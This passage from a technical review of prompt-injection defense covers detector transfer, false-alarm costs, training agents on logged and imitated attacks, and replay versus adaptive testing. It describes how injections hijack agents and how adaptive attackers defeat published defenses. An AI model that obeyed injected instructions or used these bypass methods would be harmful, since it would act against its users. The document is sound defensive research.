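| Average attention | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Weighted attention heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Activations | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.91 |

The detectors trained on the game performed close to chance on AgentDojo, although two of the three methods worked well when trained on AgentDojo itself. One reason may be that attacks in the two datasets affect attention differently. In the one model that Kawasaki and Lee examined closely, LLMail-Inject attacks drew attention away from the user's request in almost every head. In AgentDojo, 42% of the heads gave the request more attention during an attack. A detector trained on the game would therefore learn the wrong direction of change for many heads.

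There were only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figures could easily change with more data. The 0.99 is also suspect because players wrote the attack emails and a language model rewrote the harmless ones, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize the rewriting.

Hashmi and colleagues used a much simpler classifier that counts words and word pairs. It had an AUC of 0.57 on BIPIA after training on LLMail-Inject, compared with 0.90 after training on BIPIA. Transfer in the other direction worked better, with an AUC of 0.78 on LLMail-Inject after training on BIPIA, perhaps because BIPIA's attacks have more varied goals.

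They then built a larger detector that also compares the email with the user's request, and trained it on both datasets plus some of the harmless NotInject sentences. They tested it on held-out NotInject sentences and on 1,272 attacks on simulated agents in nine fields, which Nvidia had published and the detector had not trained on. A version with a strict threshold flagged 2.1% of the harmless sentences and caught only 2.3% of the attacks. A version with a lenient threshold caught all the attacks but flagged 27.7% of the harmless sentences. GPT-4.1 mini, prompted as a judge and given no training examples, caught 75.2% of the attacks and flagged 1.5% of the harmless sentences.

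These experiments change both the attacks and the surrounding text, so they can't show how much each contributes to the loss in performance. They do show that a detector's high score on held-out game attacks doesn't reliably predict how well it will protect an agent.

### Training on tool outputs directly

Training on tool outputs from the start gave much better results. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) had language models write attacks against agents that use business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. They trained a small detector on 660 tool responses containing attacks and 3,070 harmless ones, many of them recorded while agents did ordinary tasks. On four applications that were not in the training data, including Slack and Salesforce, the detector caught 99.2% of 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 harmless responses from real agent runs.

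The detector caught 85.5% and 90.0% of attacks from two models that were left out of its training data. These rates are probably a better guide to how it would perform against new attackers. Dingeto and Leeney note that their attacks share surface features, such as imitation audit-log entries. A small detector can learn these easily, but a crowd of players would not all use them. The researchers also work for a company that sells software for connecting agents to such applications.

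The smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the 133 attacks but caught about 61% on each of Liu's agent benchmarks. Most of AgentDojo's attacks openly tell the model what to do, while Dingeto and Leeney's attacks look like routine business notes. Liu also lowered Prompt Guard 2's threshold until it flagged 1% of harmless outputs, while Dingeto and Leeney left it at the default.

### The same detector in different tests

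Many of these studies include ProtectAI v2, and its results can vary a lot from one test to another. The table gives the released model's rates, without retraining.

| Test material | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Akhi: encoded instructions | 98% | 88% |
| Liu: AgentDojo outputs | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| Dingeto and Leeney: business tool responses | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| Liu: BIPIA | 9.0% | 12.6% |
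| Fomin: indirect injections from public datasets | 8% | 4.2% |

On BIPIA and the business tool responses, it flagged harmless text more often than attacks.

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) studied this variation on 694 prompts from three public datasets, using detectors they trained themselves. They use "regime" to mean a particular combination of attacks and harmless text. At a 1% false-positive rate, their DeBERTa detector caught 74% of attacks from the training sources. It caught 34% when it had to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions, 35% when it had to distinguish injections from NotInject sentences, and 10% in a larger set of injections and ordinary prompts.

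No detector was best in every test. In the NotInject test, a classifier that only counts words and word pairs had the best balanced F1 at the threshold chosen during training, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda improved the word-counting classifier's F1 on the training sources by adding indicators for typical attack phrases. In the NotInject test, however, these indicators reduced its detection at a 5% false-positive rate from 54% to 5%, because the harmless sentences contain similar phrases. All of these tests used prompts rather than tool outputs, and one used harmful requests rather than injections, so the rates are weak evidence of how well the detectors would protect agents. The results still suggest that a developer should choose a detector by its performance at the false-positive rate the agent can tolerate.

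### What false alarms cost

That tolerable rate is lower than it might seem, because an agent reads many outputs in one task. If a detector flags 1% of harmless outputs and a task involves 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

This assumes that false alarms are independent, and Liu's data suggests that the assumption somewhat overstates the problem. His AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 outputs, so PIGuard's false alarm rate of 29.5% per output would have stopped about 71% of tasks if the alarms were independent. It stopped 59.8%, because some tasks have several false alarms and others have few outputs to flag.

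To interrupt only 1% of 20-output tasks, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per output. If it flags none of n independent harmless outputs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a developer would need to test around 6,000 such outputs without a false alarm to show that the rate is low enough. Dingeto and Leeney's result of zero false alarms in 110 is compatible with a rate of 2.7%, which would interrupt about 42% of 20-output tasks.

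The rarity of real attacks makes alerts hard to trust as well. Suppose one output in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 82.2% of attacks with 1% false alarms, like Horizon-Labs on AgentDojo at Liu's threshold. Out of 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are malicious, and the detector catches about 82 of them;
- 99,900 are harmless, and it flags 999 of them.

Only 82 of the 1,081 alerts, about 8%, are correct. Catching every attack would raise this to just 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 45%. The problem is hard to see on a test set because attacks make up so much of it. With BIPIA's mix of 2,435 attacks and 1,200 harmless inputs, more than 99% of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

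A developer can also make each false alarm less disruptive. The bank's password confirmation contains nothing a stranger could have written, so the detector didn't need to read it. When an output could contain a stranger's text, the software could send it to a slower judge if the detector flags it, before interrupting the user. In the example, the software would call the judge about 1,100 times instead of 100,000.

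Another option is to remove the suspicious passage and let the task continue. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used simulated attacks to train a model to do this. The model receives the user's request along with the data, so it can keep instructions that belong in the data, such as the items in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Across three benchmarks, attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, and the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%. The filter can still do harm if it removes a legitimate sentence, since the user may not notice that it is missing.

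### Building the examples from a log

Liu designed his replay method for testing, but it would also suit training. A developer with the game's simulated tools can run the same calls with and without a logged attack and save both outputs exactly as the agent would receive them. Each pair differs only in the attack, so the detector can't infer the label from the format or topic. If the detector will protect an agent outside the game, the developer should instead put the attacks into that agent's own tool outputs, in fields that strangers can write to.

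Real agents make wrong tool calls, get error messages and open irrelevant pages. The harmless training examples should therefore include outputs from ordinary runs as well as from correct tool calls, as Dingeto and Leeney's did.

The training data also needs to include harmless instructions. The first word-counting detector that Hashmi and colleagues trained on LLMail-Inject and BIPIA together flagged 65.2% of NotInject sentences. Adding some of those sentences to the training data cut this to 0.6%, while F1 on BIPIA fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Instead raising a trained detector's threshold until it flagged about 5% of the sentences left it catching just 36.9% of BIPIA attacks, so a higher threshold clearly can't replace harmless training examples. As with PIGuard, the false-positive rate on real email would probably be higher.

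Adding more attacks of the same kinds may improve a detector very little. A detector that Akhi trained on a quarter of the training data was 76.2% accurate on the test with new attack types, about the same as one trained on the full set. It is more useful to collect attacks with formats and goals that the log lacks, along with harmless counterparts for each.

The developer should then set the threshold on harmless outputs from tasks that appear in neither the training data nor the final test. The number of outputs limits how low a false-positive rate the developer can target. With 500 outputs, for example, a rate of 0.1% would amount to less than one output.

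## Training the agent on logged and imitated attacks

An attack that gets past a detector will still work unless the agent has learned to ignore it. A developer can use the same log to train the agent, which, unlike many detectors, has access to the user's request. But training the agent is riskier, because a mistake can affect every task, while a detector's mistakes affect only the texts it flags.

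### What a training example contains

A training example consists of the context, the injected text and the response the agent should have given. In the Arena's email scenario, the context is the user's request and the messages the agent has retrieved, including the one with the injection. In the correct response, the agent summarizes the messages, mentions the urgent deadline and leaves the notice about it marked as unread.

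Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a desired response. Preference training adds an undesired response, here one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to favor the desired one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response and is rewarded if it finishes the user's task without taking the harmful action. This method needs no pre-written responses, but it requires working copies of the scenario's tools and a reliable judge, such as the Arena's program for checking tool calls.

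Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Meta-SecAlign* a form of preference training that needs no attack log. They start from a general collection of requests with data attached, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish. They then insert an unrelated instruction from another example into the data. The desired response is the original model's answer to the request without the insertion, and the undesired response is its answer to the inserted instruction alone. The software marks the data as untrusted, and the model learns to ignore any instruction in the marked part.

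A developer with a log of real attacks can insert those instead, but should obtain the desired and undesired responses differently than Meta-SecAlign does. Meta-SecAlign inserts harmless instructions, so the model readily answers them. If the model received a logged attack on its own, it might refuse, and a refusal doesn't show how a hijacked agent behaves. The harmful tool call recorded in the log is a better undesired response.

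The desired response should come from the model that the developer is training, even though the log contains good responses from other models. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on its own responses, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on SEP, a test with simple instructions hidden in data. When they trained it on responses from GPT-5, a stronger model, the rate was 36.2%. The model also finished fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 57.7% instead of 84.5%. The researchers attribute this to the model spending its training learning to imitate another model's style. The developer can easily avoid the problem by removing the injection from the logged context and running their own model on what remains, but this only works for tasks that the model can already do.

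### When the agent ignores its user

SecAlign, the earlier method that Meta-SecAlign improves on, used training examples with every injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the user's request comes last, after a long system message with several instructions, so the trained model ignored that request. For example, it returned an empty reply when the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

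Putting about half of the injections at the beginning of the data fixed most of this.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo tasks finished, no attack | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Original SecAlign | 6.2% | 0% |
| Own responses, injections at the end | 15.5% | 0% |
| Own responses, injections at either end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Choosing a model by attack success alone would mean choosing one of the two that barely work. The rise in task completion from 59.8% to 84.5% is specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to make tool calls or repeated them in a loop. The same training slightly lowered Qwen3.6 27B's task completion, from 89.7% to 87.6%.

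An agent trained on an attack log can learn similar shortcuts. Each Arena scenario has only one place where the attacker can write, so the agent could learn to ignore all marketing messages or all product reviews. The developer should move the attacks to other fields that strangers can write to and add harmless text in the original places.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data, for example to do everything on a colleague's to-do list. Meta-SecAlign excludes this case because it assumes that the agent should follow no instruction in untrusted text. Attack logs are unlikely to help, because players write their instructions to make the agent do something harmful. The developer therefore has to write examples in which the user asks the agent to do what an email says and the agent carries out the relevant parts.

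Some evidence suggests that the training doesn't stop a model from understanding instructions in data. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues asked models to rewrite commands without carrying them out, the trained Llama model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original. But rewriting commands is easier than deciding which ones the user wants obeyed.

### Imitating the first round of attacks

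A log contains a limited number of attacks, but a language model trained on them can write more like them. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest test of whether such imitations help against later human attacks. It used Adversarial NLI, whose three rounds of human attacks were already complete.

1. They trained BERT on ordinary inference data and then on the 16,946 training examples from the first round.
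2. They trained a generator, T5, on the same first-round attacks. Given a passage and the intended label, it learned to write the sentence that a crowdworker had written.
3. They had the generator write up to 100 new sentences for each passage.
4. They trained BERT further on these sentences.
5. They tested BERT on the second and third rounds, which neither model had seen.

T5 was no better at the task than BERT, so a more capable teacher should not be the reason for any improvement. A second version of the generator used a small classifier to steer each word toward the intended label. This version mostly recombined phrases from existing attacks. For example, it combined a sentence about a county's growing population with one about a mountain resort to make a sentence about the resort's growing population.

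The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent; guessing would score about 33. TextFooler and BERT-Attack are programs that replace words in existing attacks with similar ones.

| Further training after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| Direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Steered imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| Steered imitations of ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
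| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |

When trained on human attacks from the first round, BERT did no better than guessing on later attacks. When trained on generated imitations of those attacks, it scored about 6 to 10 points above guessing. Training on the same generator's imitations of ordinary data did not produce this improvement, so the improvement depended on having human attacks to imitate.

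Sinha and colleagues also trained a classifier on the human attacks from the first two rounds, and it scored 38.4% on the third. On this test, imitating the first round therefore helped about as much as collecting another 45,460 human examples. Imitating both rounds raised the score to 42.8%. In Nie and colleagues' original experiment, BERT scored only 33.4% on the third round after training on the first two, so these scores depend on details of the training.

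### What made the imitations useful

The attacks that fooled models most often were the least useful for training. Against three versions of BERT, correctly labeled TextFooler attacks succeeded 94% to 98% of the time, while the two kinds of imitated attacks succeeded 76% to 88%. But training on TextFooler's attacks lowered accuracy on the second round.

The TextFooler result looks suspicious, however. After that training, BERT scored 13% and 7% on two ordinary inference datasets, far below chance. Training on useless data should move a classifier's accuracy toward chance. A score of 7% means it was consistently wrong, perhaps because of an error in the labels or code. BERT-Attack is probably the fairer comparison. Training on its examples lowered accuracy on the second round by 3.5 points and raised it on the third by about 2.

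Sinha and colleagues checked 100 direct imitations and found that only 39 had the right label, barely more than chance, compared with 78 for the steered imitations. Both kinds still improved the classifier, which the researchers call surprising and don't explain. Some of the benefit probably comes from seeing more sentences in the style of the attacks, whatever their labels. Labels should be less of a problem for an agent, because the correct response to any imitated injection is to continue with the user's task. A developer would still have to remove imitations that contain no attack.

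In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues varied how many human attacks the generator learned from and had it write 10,000 direct imitations each time.

| Human attacks given to the generator | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No generator | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| 100 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 8,192 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

Giving the generator about 1,000 human attacks was enough to help, but giving it 100 did harm. The classifier, however, had still trained on the whole first round, so the test doesn't show that a developer with a log of only 1,000 attacks would get the same benefit.

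Adding more imitated attacks helped up to a point. With a generator trained on the full first round, increasing the number of imitations from 10,000 to 850,000 raised accuracy on the second round from 32.3% to 39.1%. Doubling that number lowered accuracy to 37.9%.

Training on the attacks lowered BERT's accuracy on the original task, MNLI, from 86% to 77% after the first round of human attacks, and to between 66% and 69% after the imitations. The last stage apparently used only generated sentences, so mixing in ordinary examples would probably help, as it did with a similar loss in question answering.

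A second experiment, on hate speech, gave weaker results. Training on steered imitations raised the classifier's AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round they imitated, but by only 0.02, about one standard error, on the two later rounds. In both experiments, people had written the later attacks against other models, and nobody attacked the retrained classifiers.

### Multiplying one example of each attack

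Language models can now imitate an attack without first training on thousands of attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a model one successful jailbreak from each of up to six strategies. The model wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the style but changing the harmful request. The researchers then used the variants and ordinary user questions to train a detector that screens prompts.

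Across three chat models, this cut the success of new jailbreaks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. The alterations included a different code, added misspellings and a new fictional setting.

The researchers kept the size of the training set constant, so they could also measure how much the variants contributed. When the set contained only the original examples, repeated many times, jailbreaks of both kinds succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to 1.3%. A method that had a language model write text-matching rules also did well on familiar strategies, but much worse on the altered ones.

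The detector handled harmless questions almost as well as before, although the test questions came from the same collection as those in the training data. Programs generated all the jailbreaks, and every test used a strategy the detector had seen in some form. Peng and colleagues therefore show that a developer can respond quickly to a known kind of attack, but not that the variants protect against a kind nobody has logged.

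This suggests generating variants of a few examples of each kind of attack in a log, rather than training on thousands of copies of the most popular template. A rare attack from a one-time player could then have as much influence as one that a prolific player sent 800 times. The variants could also train the agent itself, which Peng and colleagues did not try.

Training data can also come from rules instead of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* trained its detectors on synthetic data that language models wrote from a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content.

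### Agents trained without human attacks

Meta-SecAlign trains a model on simple synthetic injections unrelated to agents, yet it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on Qwen3.6 27B from 26.7% to 2.2%. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with a filter trained on simulated attacks. Neither training set included the attacks used in the tests.

Attackers who search for weaknesses succeed much more often. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues used the model's gradients to find text that would make it obey an injection. These attacks succeeded 47.1% of the time on the trained Llama 70B model, compared with 98.1% on the original.

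Players also broke SecAlign 70B, which Meta entered in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark contains 217 successful attacks on it, at most nine per scenario, so players must have beaten it in at least 25 scenarios. At most 33 scenarios don't require reading a screen. Players broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. The Arena didn't include Llama 3.3 70B without the defense, so its results don't show how much the training helped.

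Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame two features of Meta-SecAlign: its training attacks are weak, and its training objective keeps the model too close to the vulnerable original. For each example, the objective depends on

margin = β × [log(P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))].

The margin measures how much more the model in training favors the desired response over the undesired one than the original model does. It equals β × [ln(P(desired) ÷ P₀(desired)) − ln(P(undesired) ÷ P₀(undesired))], where P is the probability that the model in training gives a response after reading the injected data, P₀ is the same probability for the original model, and β is a constant. Training pushes the model toward the desired response with a strength of 1 ÷ (1 + e^margin), so the push weakens as the model improves on the original. But the original is vulnerable to injections, so a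 model can be much better than it and still be easy to hijack.

SecPO calculates P₀ from the data without the injection, since a perfectly secure model would respond as if the injection weren't there. Suppose β is 0.1, and the original model prefers the bad response by 20 on the log scale with the injection but the good response by 30 without it. Suppose also that halfway through training, the new model prefers the good response by 10 despite the injection. The usual margin is then 0.1 × (10 + 20) = 3, so the push is down to 0.05. SecPO's margin is 0.1 × (10 − 30) = −2, so the push is still 0.88.

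If an injection did not change the original model's preference, the two margins are the same. SecPO therefore gives relatively more weight to attacks that do affect the model. This could suit a log of mostly failed attacks, because the developer could keep them without letting the least effective ones dominate training.

To get stronger training attacks, Chen, Peng and colleagues had a language model refine injections against the model being trained, then used the best of 240 for each training example. They tested the defense with three other attack methods. Compared with Meta-SecAlign, the stronger training attacks alone reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and a new training objective reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. With 800 attempts per AgentDojo task, the strongest method had a success rate of 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against the new model, both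 based on Qwen3.6 27B. The new model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary abilities.

They also released the refined attacks as a training set, in effect a log made by a program. Training on this set without further search still reduced attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. So a fixed collection can protect against attackers who adapt, at least when its attacks are strong. But all of these attackers were programs, and human players may find other weaknesses.

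### Laboratories and automated attackers

OpenAI now relies heavily on automated attackers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning for the company's browser agent. According to ITPro, OpenAI keeps retraining the agent on what this attacker finds, "prioritizing the attacks where the target agents currently fail". That makes sense for fixing known weaknesses quickly, but the question-answering experiments suggest that training should also include some unsuccessful attacks and ordinary tasks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

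Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. They build GPT-Red's training scenarios from ordinary agent tasks, which can supply far more scenarios than the 41 in a competition.

One argument against relying on logs is that attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are limited in number, so a model quickly overfits to their patterns. This fits the evidence that players reuse templates. However, the argument applies to small, repetitive collections, and a developer can reduce both problems by selecting among the attacks and generating more from them.

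GPT-Red also broke far more scenarios from the Arena than human players did, even though it had trained on different goals and environments. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human players when it had to write a single attack without testing it. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning likewise improved an attacker on goals absent from its training. But breaking more scenarios doesn't prove that an attacker's data is better for training. TextFooler had the highest success rate in Sinha and colleagues' comparison, but its attacks weren't the best training data.

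It is unclear how much competition data labs use in training. Gray Swan shares attacks with the labs whose models took part, but none seems to have published whether it trained on them or what the results were.

### Human, imitated and synthetic attacks compared

These studies all ask whether training stops attacks that the training data did not contain, but "new" means something different in each.

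| Training attacks | What was new in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One round of human attacks | Later human rounds | 32.5% and 29.4% accuracy, no better than guessing |
| The same round plus imitations | The same later rounds | 43.4% and about 40% accuracy |
| One jailbreak per strategy, multiplied | Altered versions of the same strategies | Attack success cut by 93.6% |
| Simple synthetic injections | An automated attacker with 800 attempts per task | 78.8% attack success |
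| Synthetic injections refined by search | The same attacker | 8.8% attack success, partly due to the new objective |

The first two rows are directly comparable, as are the last two. In both pairs, developers got more protection by improving the collection of attacks without asking people for more. The table does not compare human and synthetic attacks for training an agent, and no published experiment seems to do so on equal terms.

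An experiment comparing logged, imitated and automated attacks would need to keep the agent, tasks and desired responses the same. One copy of the agent would train on 2,000 logged attacks, another on 2,000 imitations of them, and a third on 2,000 attacks from an automated search. A fourth could train on a mixture, since human attacks may include methods that a search seldom finds. The test would use scenarios and attackers new to all four copies, and would also check how well they perform ordinary tasks.

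Until someone runs that experiment, a developer with a log of human attacks has good reason to use both those and automated attacks. A language model can generate variations on each kind of attack in the log, and an automated attacker can then look for attacks that still work on the retrained agent. The automated attacker needs a program to check whether an attack succeeded, so human attacks and human judgments are harder to replace when success is hard to check, as with a subtly misleading summary.

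## Testing the trained defense against old and new attacks

A developer can test a trained defense by replaying attacks from its own log that were held out of training, by replaying attacks from another game, or by inviting new attackers to try to break it. The tests get stronger in that order. Held-out attacks come from the same game as the training data, and often from the same players. Attacks from another game involve different rules and players, and new attackers can also adapt to the defense. The developer also needs to run ordinary tasks alongside each test.

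### Why replay flatters a defense

Replaying logged attacks against the trained defense takes little effort, and anyone with the log can repeat the test. If the defense still fails against old attacks, the result is conclusive and no new attacks are needed, but blocking the old ones is much weaker evidence that the defense works.

Players rewrite an attack until it works on the model they are attacking, so the logged text suits that model's weaknesses. The same text may fail against a new defense even if changing a few words would beat it. Attacks that worked once also often fail on a rerun, so the developer has to replay them against the undefended model too. If 60 of 100 logged successes work again without the defense and 50 work with it, the defense accounts for only ten of the 50 failures.

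The new model's training may also have included the attacks' text or method. Wallace and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in several ways and got very different results.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Replay of human attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | None (the grader wrongly counted one) |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the Arena's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts |
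| Strong GPT-Red attacks, datasets and tasks held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

For the held-out tests, GPT-5.6 was trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested on the stronger half. One dataset from each domain and all coding tasks were also kept out of training. Replaying old attacks can therefore produce high success rates if the developer selects strong ones. The closest comparison is between the human attacks and GPT-Red's new ones, because both used the Arena's scenarios. A developer who had replayed only the human attacks would have reported that GPT-5.6 could not be hijacked.

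Training on GPT-Red's attacks probably helped GPT-5.6 against the human ones. The most successful strategy in the Arena was to write text that imitates the model's own reasoning, and GPT-Red found a version independently. In a separate test of this strategy with direct injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. So even if GPT-5.6 never trained on the text of the human attacks, it had trained on one of their main methods, which is good for users but means the replay tested it on familiar material.

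Replaying attacks can also produce apparent successes that the attacks did not cause. *CT0* (2026) describes a language model specialized in cybersecurity. Its developers replayed 89 of the Arena's 95 public attacks, along with 28 neutral inputs with no attack. In one scenario, both their model and the general-purpose model they compared it with took the target action on the neutral input. Without that control, a program checking for the action would have counted it as a successful injection.

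Another problem is that replaying a recorded conversation on a different model can make that model behave unexpectedly, as Reflection AI notes in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. An agent that loses track of the task may fail to carry out the attack for reasons unrelated to security.

### What Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate proves

When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the Arena's 2,679 benchmark attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Players had attacked the older model during the competition but not the newer one, so the comparison favors the newer one.

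That advantage explains only a small part of the gap. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 worked on it again, about 37% of the others must have worked too, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, around the time of the competition. So the drop is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro resists many attacks that worked on other models in late 2025.

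This result does not prove that people attacking Gemini 3 Pro would succeed only a third as often, because they would start from the 16% of attacks that still work and revise the rest. It also does not identify the cause of the improvement. Settings alone can change the rate, which was 30% for the version of Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% for the version without it. A direct comparison would put both Gemini models in a later competition, under hidden names and in the same scenarios.

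The 16% also isn't an estimate of how often an attacker's attempts would succeed, because every replayed attack had already worked at least once. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.5% per chat in the competition and 2.5% in the replay. A developer can compare two replay rates or two competition rates, but not a replay rate with a competition rate.

### When the test set targets one of the models

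A test set made by attacking one model can also rank models in the wrong order. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 language models and four datasets of inference and commonsense questions. They fitted simple classifiers to one model's internal representations of the questions, then deleted the test questions these classifiers usually got right. They repeated this with each of the 18 models as the filter and tested all 18 on every filtered set.

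Stronger filters made the test harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The order of the models changed from one filter to another, partly because the scores were so close together that a few answers could change a rank. The filters were also biased against the models used to make them. Almost every model fell several places when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The filters also tended to keep questions whose labels people disagreed about.

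The evidence from attacks written by people is more limited. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, where crowdworkers had tried to fool RoBERTa, its large version scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. Crowdworkers had targeted only two of the 18 models, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and measuring a test's difficulty on models other than the one used to build it.

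The same bias arises when a developer compares a defended model with the original using attacks that beat the original. Using attacks collected against a third model is fairer. Giving each version its own attackers, with the same number of attempts and the same information, is better still.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses against such attackers, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 participants. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows how often the automated attacks succeeded.

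| Defense | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasize the trusted instructions in the prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
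| ProtectAI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defense |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. On AgentDojo's standard attacks, the success rate was as low as 1% for the two defenses that emphasize trusted instructions and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. Human players also succeeded, 265 times against Spotlighting, 178 times against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 times against MELON. In a subset of scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

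Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks, such as an attack log, doesn't generalize to attackers who adapt, and that earlier work on image classifiers found the same. Generating new attacks against the model during training did help there, but only against the kinds of attack used. The later SecPO experiment fits this only partly, because training on its saved attacks helped even without further search.

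The twelve defenses may still have some value. The percentages seem to count test cases that an attacker eventually broke, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately let attacks use large amounts of computing. A defense that raised the number of attempts needed from five to 500 could end up with the same 95% as one that made no difference. They did not measure how many more attempts each defense required, which matters for many real attackers. They also followed each defense's original tests, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defenses. They consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

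Nobody has published a comparable human test of the newest agents and defenses. The detailed analysis of the Arena covers models from 2025. Reflection AI entered Beam in the large contest that Gray Swan opened in October 2026, whose targets include both the model and the software that runs the agent. Contractors also spent 1,500 hours attacking versions of Beam, but they were looking for harmful answers rather than testing injections. Reflection trained the model on failures from earlier rounds, which improves a model but doesn't measure how secure the final version is.

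### Ordinary work during an attack

An attack that fails to hijack an agent can still stop it from finishing its task, and a developer who reports only attack success would miss this. In one of Reflection AI's two test suites, a fixed injection succeeded in only 0.2% of episodes against Kimi K3, but the share of users' tasks the model finished fell from 81.7% to 76.2%. The injection never succeeded against GLM-5.3, but task completion fell from 85.0% to 80.0%.

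Small task sets can also exaggerate how much a defense reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. When Reflection added its safety policy to GLM-5.3's prompt, task completion without attacks fell by five percentage points in the same suite, or three of its 60 user tasks. The developer needs enough ordinary tasks to tell a real loss from a few unlucky runs.

In the other suite, based on AgentDojo, Reflection's policy cut the fixed injection's success rate against another model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also had rates near 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Reflection's policy might do better against adaptive attacks, but its result on the fixed injection is no reason to expect that.

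### How many attempts a claim needs

Suppose a defense stops 300 independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success. The probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

That may not be low enough. At a rate of 0.5% per attempt, an attacker with 500 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

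1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

A defense that fails on 0.5% of attempts would also pass the 300-attempt test about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). To show that an attacker with 500 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, the developer would need about 29,000 attempts with no successes.

Both calculations assume that one attempt has no effect on the next. But adaptive attackers learn from each failure, so their chance of success can rise. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 attempts. The probability of at least one success in 500 attempts is then about 96%, whereas extrapolating from the rate in the first 100 attempts would give 39%. Attackers can also reuse an attack that worked, so successes tend to come in groups.

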